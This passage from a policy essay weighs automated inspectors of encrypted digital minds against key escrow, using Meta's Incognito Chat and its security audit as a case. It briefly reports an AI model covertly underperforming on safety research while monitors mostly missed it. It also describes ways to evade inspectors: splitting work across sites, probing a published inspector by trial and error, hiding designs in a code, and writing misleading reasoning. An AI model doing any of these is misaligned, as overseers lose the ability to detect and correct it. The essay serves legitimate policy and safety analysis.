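3. The chip issues a signed statement of which code it is running. The overseer and the mind each compare this with the agreed version, and the mind can refuse to move in if the two differ.
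4. From time to time, the controller lets the inspector examine the decrypted state.
5. The inspector signs a yes or a no, and the controller sends it to the overseer.
6. The controller erases whatever else the inspector recorded.

The key never leaves the controller, so this design needs no vault of keys. But it works only if the inspector is there from the start. An overseer who discovers an encrypted mind without an inspector can't add one later, because adding one requires the key. Governments would therefore have to require inspectors by law and find hardware that might be running minds without them.

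If the verdict is yes, an overseer would want to see what the inspector had found, just as Garfinkel's officer opens the bag when the dog barks. The controller could release part of the mind's state when it receives a judge's signed order, but a thief who stole the judge's signing key could then open any mind whose controller accepted such orders, much as if the thief had robbed an escrow agency. If the controller never releases anything, the overseer can still pause the mind and question its owner, but the only basis for doing so is a program's one-word verdict.

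### What each party has to trust

The mind and its owner have to trust that the controller is running the program they agreed to, and that nothing but the verdict gets out. The overseer has to trust a verdict from Ben's machine.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study chips that would report what their owners use them for. They point out that engineers normally protect a chip to keep outsiders away from its user's secrets, but here the user may be the attacker. Today's secure enclaves were not designed to withstand an owner who can work on the chip undisturbed.

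One defence they discuss is an enclosure that deletes the chip's keys when someone opens it. This is reasonable for a company's AI model, which the company can reload from a backup. An emulated person in a sealed home might have no backup that another key could open, so a sensor that went off by mistake could kill them.

Ben could also leave the inspector alone but limit what it sees. O'Gara and colleagues expect evaders to spread their work over several data centres so that no observer sees all of it. Five inspectors might each examine one-fifth of a weapons project and find only ordinary chemistry. Because they forget what they saw, they could not compare findings afterwards.

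An inspector that keeps no record also causes trouble for honest people. An innocent mind can't show why an alarm was wrong, and an auditor can't go back to look for plots the inspector missed. The controller could store an encrypted record in the mind's own home, for the accused to release if it helped them. That would solve the problem for the innocent, but an auditor still couldn't look for missed plots.

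Publishing the inspector's source code reassures the minds under inspection, but it also gives Ben a copy to practise on. If the inspector catches 99% of disguised weapon projects, and Ben can keep inventing disguises, he needs about a hundred attempts on average to find one that works. Matt Blaze forged Clipper's fields by similar trial and error. The NSA could slow his search, but nobody can limit how often Ben runs a program on his own computer. An inspector that can recognise a new weapon must also contain a good deal of knowledge about weapons, so publishing all of it might give Ben the expertise he lacks.

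Garfinkel discusses the same conflict in ordinary policing, where officials keep their methods secret so that people can't get round them. He cites 2016 work by Joshua Kroll that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. An agency can often use such a proof to show the public that it is still following an approved procedure, and that the procedure has certain properties such as fairness, without revealing the details. A panel could similarly approve a secret inspector, and every mind could verify that its controller contained the approved version. The minds would still have to trust the panel about what the inspector looked for.

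Bostrom and Shulman consider a related problem, in which two rival powers want an AI to enforce a treaty between them. If the powers build it together, the more skilled one may hide a flaw that the other can't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting the less skilled power design the AI and the more skilled one check it, which works as long as the less skilled power can design a good enough AI. For inspecting minds, this might mean that privacy groups write the inspection program and intelligence agencies test it. The privacy groups would then have to write a program that can spot a weapon no one has seen before.

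### Incognito Chat

A simpler version of this arrangement already exists. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app.

Before Ann's phone sends a question, it requests signed proof from the server's hardware of which code is running, a check known as attestation. The phone compares this proof with a log maintained by another company, Cloudflare, and sends nothing if the two don't match. If they do, it sends the encrypted question to a secure enclave, where the model answers it. Safety programs in the same enclave read the question and the answer, and can trigger a refusal even if the model would have replied.

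Refusals leave the enclave encrypted, like every other answer. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Meta's ordinary systems therefore never receive the question, the safety program's result or the refusal. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, adds that the design hides even the amount of traffic to the safety programs, because an observer could use it to guess their results.

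So a program in a product meant for ordinary phones can examine a whole conversation, act on a narrow judgement and forget the rest. But Incognito Chat refuses requests without reporting anybody. If Ben asks it for a poison, it refuses, and he can rephrase the question. If he keeps trying to get round the safeguards, it blocks him temporarily, but nobody at Meta learns why.

Christakis and Swire list the drawbacks of this. The safety programs will miss ambiguous requests, new tricks, harmful questions disguised as fiction and plans that build up over many messages. They miss these in ordinary chatbots too, but there the company can review the conversation afterwards. Meta will presumably refer fewer people to the police. It also can't train its models on the conversations, and users lose their history when they leave the chat.

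A company that can't read its chatbot's conversations may also be harder to hold responsible for them. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, and a company that can't read conversations knows less. Companies may therefore have a financial reason to adopt designs that prevent them from reading conversations, whatever they think about privacy. Christakis and Swire conclude that anyone who wants to hold Meta to account will have to examine how it designed the safeguards, because there will be no conversations to review. In eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, the security expert Alan Woodward also warns of a lack of accountability for the AI's answers.

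Refusing without reporting is the mildest method for a chatbot, since the user loses only an answer. It would also be mild for a digital person if the controller only declined to send out a weapon design. It could be among the harshest methods if the controller stopped the person from thinking about weapons at all, because that would alter their thoughts, which is more clearly wrong than looking at them under both Article 18 and Mendlow's argument.

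A system that did report people would need rules about what it could report. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests some for AI companies that monitor their users. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure. The law could forbid companies from handing over unflagged conversations in bulk, set deadlines for deleting data, and stop the police from using the data to pursue lesser crimes. An automated inspector for minds would combine such rules with an enclosure like Incognito Chat's.

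### What the auditors found

Meta hired outside specialists to attack the system underneath Incognito Chat. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes a 12-week review that found 28 issues, eight of high severity. The review dates from August 2025, so it covered the shared platform before Meta announced the chat product. NCC Group (2025) had separately examined a service on the same platform that summarises WhatsApp messages.

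Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of the serious flaws, and each has a counterpart in a system that inspects minds.

The enclave read some configuration files after the chip had taken its fingerprint of the code. A dishonest employee at Meta could have used such a file to load extra software that copied every message to a secret server, while users' phones still received valid proof that the enclave was running the approved code. In an inspector, the same flaw would let an official add a second question without the mind or anyone else noticing.

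The proof also did not show when the hardware had issued it. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its proof and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the old proof to phones indefinitely. Ben could use a similar flaw against the overseer by replaying a clean verdict from last year.

Two further flaws involved the computer hosting the enclave. It could present nonexistent devices to the enclave, which would then give them access to memory that should have stayed private. The system also relied on the hardware's own report of which security updates were installed, so hardware with known weaknesses could pass as up to date.

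Christakis and Swire write that Meta fixed all eight serious flaws before launch. According to Trail of Bits, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight unresolved, all of them low-severity or informational. One of the eight serious issues was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software to confirm that it matched the published version. Meta has made progress on this, but Trail of Bits says full reproducibility "remains challenging".

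The auditors blame details of the implementation and think that secure enclaves can work if developers are careful enough. That is good news for inspectors, but the flaws also support the engineers' old warning about complexity. A rich company built this system to protect its users and checked it before launch, yet outsiders still found eight ways to undermine it. An inspector would face more determined attackers, including some who own the hardware.

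Users still need some trust even if the code is perfect. Meta treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as something its design can't prevent. Incognito Chat can also search the web, and each search query leaves the enclave in plaintext. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to these queries, limits each to 100 characters and allows at most five per question. Even so, up to 500 characters per question can leave a well-designed sealed system, because the product would be less useful without search.

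### Escrow and inspection compared

| | Key escrow | Automated inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Officials get the complete plaintext | Officials get one verdict at a time |
| Insider abuse | Anyone with access to keys can read for personal reasons | Nobody can browse, but a dishonest programmer can change the search |
| Value as a target | Thieves want the vault | Thieves want the key that signs the inspector's updates |
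| Scale | Every request needs staff to check it | One program covers every mind, and false alarms grow with the number of minds |
| Authorisation | A court approves each search in advance | The program searches everyone, and a court may rule after an alarm |
| Who may change what it looks for | Whoever reads the plaintext | Whoever can sign an update |

The inspector does better on the first two rows. Garfinkel mentions that NSA employees looked up their partners and exes often enough for the practice to get a name, LOVEINT, a temptation that doesn't arise with software. One program is also easier to audit than thousands of analysts.

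Inspecting minds has a worse problem with authorisation than key escrow did. Clipper's designers required legal authority to tap a particular person, but an inspector examines every mind without suspecting any of them. Supporters of inspection can reply that airports scan every passenger. A privacy advocate might accept that comparison for an AI tool but reject it for a person, because airport scanners look at luggage rather than thoughts.

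### A thousand false accusations

Searching everyone also means that even very rare mistakes add up. Suppose ten of a billion digital minds are plotting to make a weapon, and the inspector catches all ten but wrongly accuses one innocent mind in a million. It would report about 1,000 innocent minds along with the ten plotters, so only about 1% of its accusations would be correct.

American courts have approved more wiretaps than that in a single year, but based on evidence about a particular suspect, whereas here the evidence would be the alarm itself. The thousand innocent people would disproportionately be toxicologists, thriller writers and others whose honest work resembles a plot, and many of them would probably set off the alarm again at the next inspection.

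For at least half of its accusations to be correct, the inspector would need a false-alarm rate of no more than one in 100 million. People can measure the error rate of software, which they can seldom do for a police officer's hunches, and Garfinkel rightly counts this as an advantage. But to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, testers would have to inspect about three million innocent minds without a false alarm, and about 300 million to show that it is below one in 100 million. The rate at which the inspector misses real plots is even harder to measure, because testers would have to invent the plots.

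A second inspector could check the first one's alarms. If its mistakes were independent of the first's and equally frequent, it would clear nearly all of the thousand innocent minds the first had flagged. But two programs trained on the same examples would tend to make the same mistakes. If the second wrongly confirmed one in ten of the innocent minds, 100 would remain alongside the ten plotters, and about 9% of accusations would be correct.

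Inspecting fewer minds helps more. If only 10,000 minds could design a weapon, and an overseer knew which, the same error rate would produce one false accusation in every hundred rounds of inspection. Daily rounds with independent errors would produce between three and four a year, few enough for a judge to study each one. O'Gara and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring only the highest-risk hardware, to protect privacy. They also warn that false alarms from their own mechanisms, even if rare for any one chip, can disrupt a cluster of thousands.

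### Decrypting and understanding

These figures depend on the assumption that an inspector with full access to a mind can tell a weapon project from other thoughts. Nobody had to assume this about telephone calls, because a decrypted message was written for another person to understand. Once PHHW DW QRRQ has been decrypted to MEET AT NOON, a reader needs no further help. A mind's state has no intended reader, and decrypting an AI model yields a very long list of numbers. Someone reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at one per second would need almost 90,000 years and still wouldn't understand any of them.

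An inspector could read whatever the mind writes down as it works. This is the easiest method, but a mind that expects an inspection can write less or write something misleading. The inspector could also look for numerical patterns that accompany particular thoughts, but this requires a science of minds that is still at an early stage for AI systems and barely exists for emulated brains. A third method is to run a copy of the mind in a staged situation and watch what it does. Privacy advocates fear that a thief would do the same thing, and if the mind is conscious, each test means creating a conscious copy in order to deceive it.

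Even developers with full access to a model's weights can explain only part of what it does. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly failed to detect a model doing worse work on some safety research without saying so.

Minds may become harder to verify as they become more capable. Bostrom and Shulman observe that even if an AI is trustworthy, people will find this hard to verify, especially if the AI is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. An inspector clever enough to understand a superhuman chemist would also be a mind that somebody has to verify, so an overseer would face the same problem twice. Bostrom and Shulman think non-experts could rely on a chain of trust, in which each person believes an authority who can check the AI or who knows someone who can. That might persuade the public to accept an inspector,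 if the experts at the end of the chain could check it.

In the 1990s both sides agreed that police who obtained the plaintext would know what the suspects had said, and they argued about the harm that such access would do. An overseer who inspects minds could cause the full loss of privacy and still learn little, because the overseer may not understand what the inspection shows. In the inequality for oversight, p × H × d > C, poor understanding lowers d, the share of the harm that oversight prevents, but does not lower C.

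An inspector is more likely to recognize a weapon design in what a mind sends out than in its thoughts. Ben has to be able to understand the design, so a program will often be able to interpret it too. A program that examined only outgoing text, much as Incognito Chat's programs examine questions and answers, would also leave the mind's thoughts private. The mind could still disguise a design in a code agreed with Ben. An inspector could prevent this by blocking everything it couldn't interpret, but it would also block harmless messages, including most of a digital person's private jokes.

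### Who controls the inspector

O'Gara and colleagues compare their proposals with the Clipper chip and expect people to be sceptical of anything that resembles it. They worry most about concentrated power, because an agency that monitored AI chips might learn a great deal about companies and the public and gain control over which AI activities were allowed. Even an honest agency would attract attackers, who could use its reporting system to steal information or its enforcement powers to shut down legitimate work. They note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much these chips would add. A program that examined thoughts would add far more, because cameras can only record what people do.

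How much power an inspection program gives officials depends largely on who can change the question it answers. A program that can answer only "is this mind designing a weapon?" reveals very little. If an official can choose new questions, yes-or-no answers are enough to extract almost anything. An eight-letter password, for example, has about 209 billion possibilities. Each answer can rule out half of those that remain, so 38 questions are enough to find it. The same official could also use other questions to find everyone who disliked the government.

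Incognito Chat shows one way to make changes visible. Meta has to record new versions of its software in Cloudflare's log, and the thresholds for some of its safety checks have their own entries. Meta lets researchers inspect the programs but keeps its models and their standing instructions private, so the log can show outsiders that these have changed but not how. This would be a serious gap in an inspector, because its model and instructions would determine what counted as a weapon.

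O'Gara and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard, in which chips would reject any update to the monitoring system unless several countries had approved it. Suppose five governments each have a signing key, and each has a 2% chance per year of misusing it or having it stolen. If any one of them could approve an update alone, the chance of a bad update would be about 10% a year. If an update needed three signatures, the chance would fall to about one in 13,000, and if it needed all five, to about one in 300 million. Each additional government with a key made everyone less safe under key escrow, but additional governments can make everyone safer here as long as each of them has to agree.

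The real risks would be larger, because a flaw in one brand of chip might expose several governments' keys at once. Requiring all five signatures would let any one government block an urgent repair, and the audit of Meta's system suggests repairs would be necessary. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise between these dangers.

O'Gara and colleagues add legal safeguards, including judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and a review of the rules at least once a year. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think people should build AI security forces only under the joint control of several groups in society, to prevent coups. But joint control blocks a change only if enough of the partners oppose it. If three of the five governments wanted to know which digital people were planning to emigrate, they would have enough signatures to approve the change.
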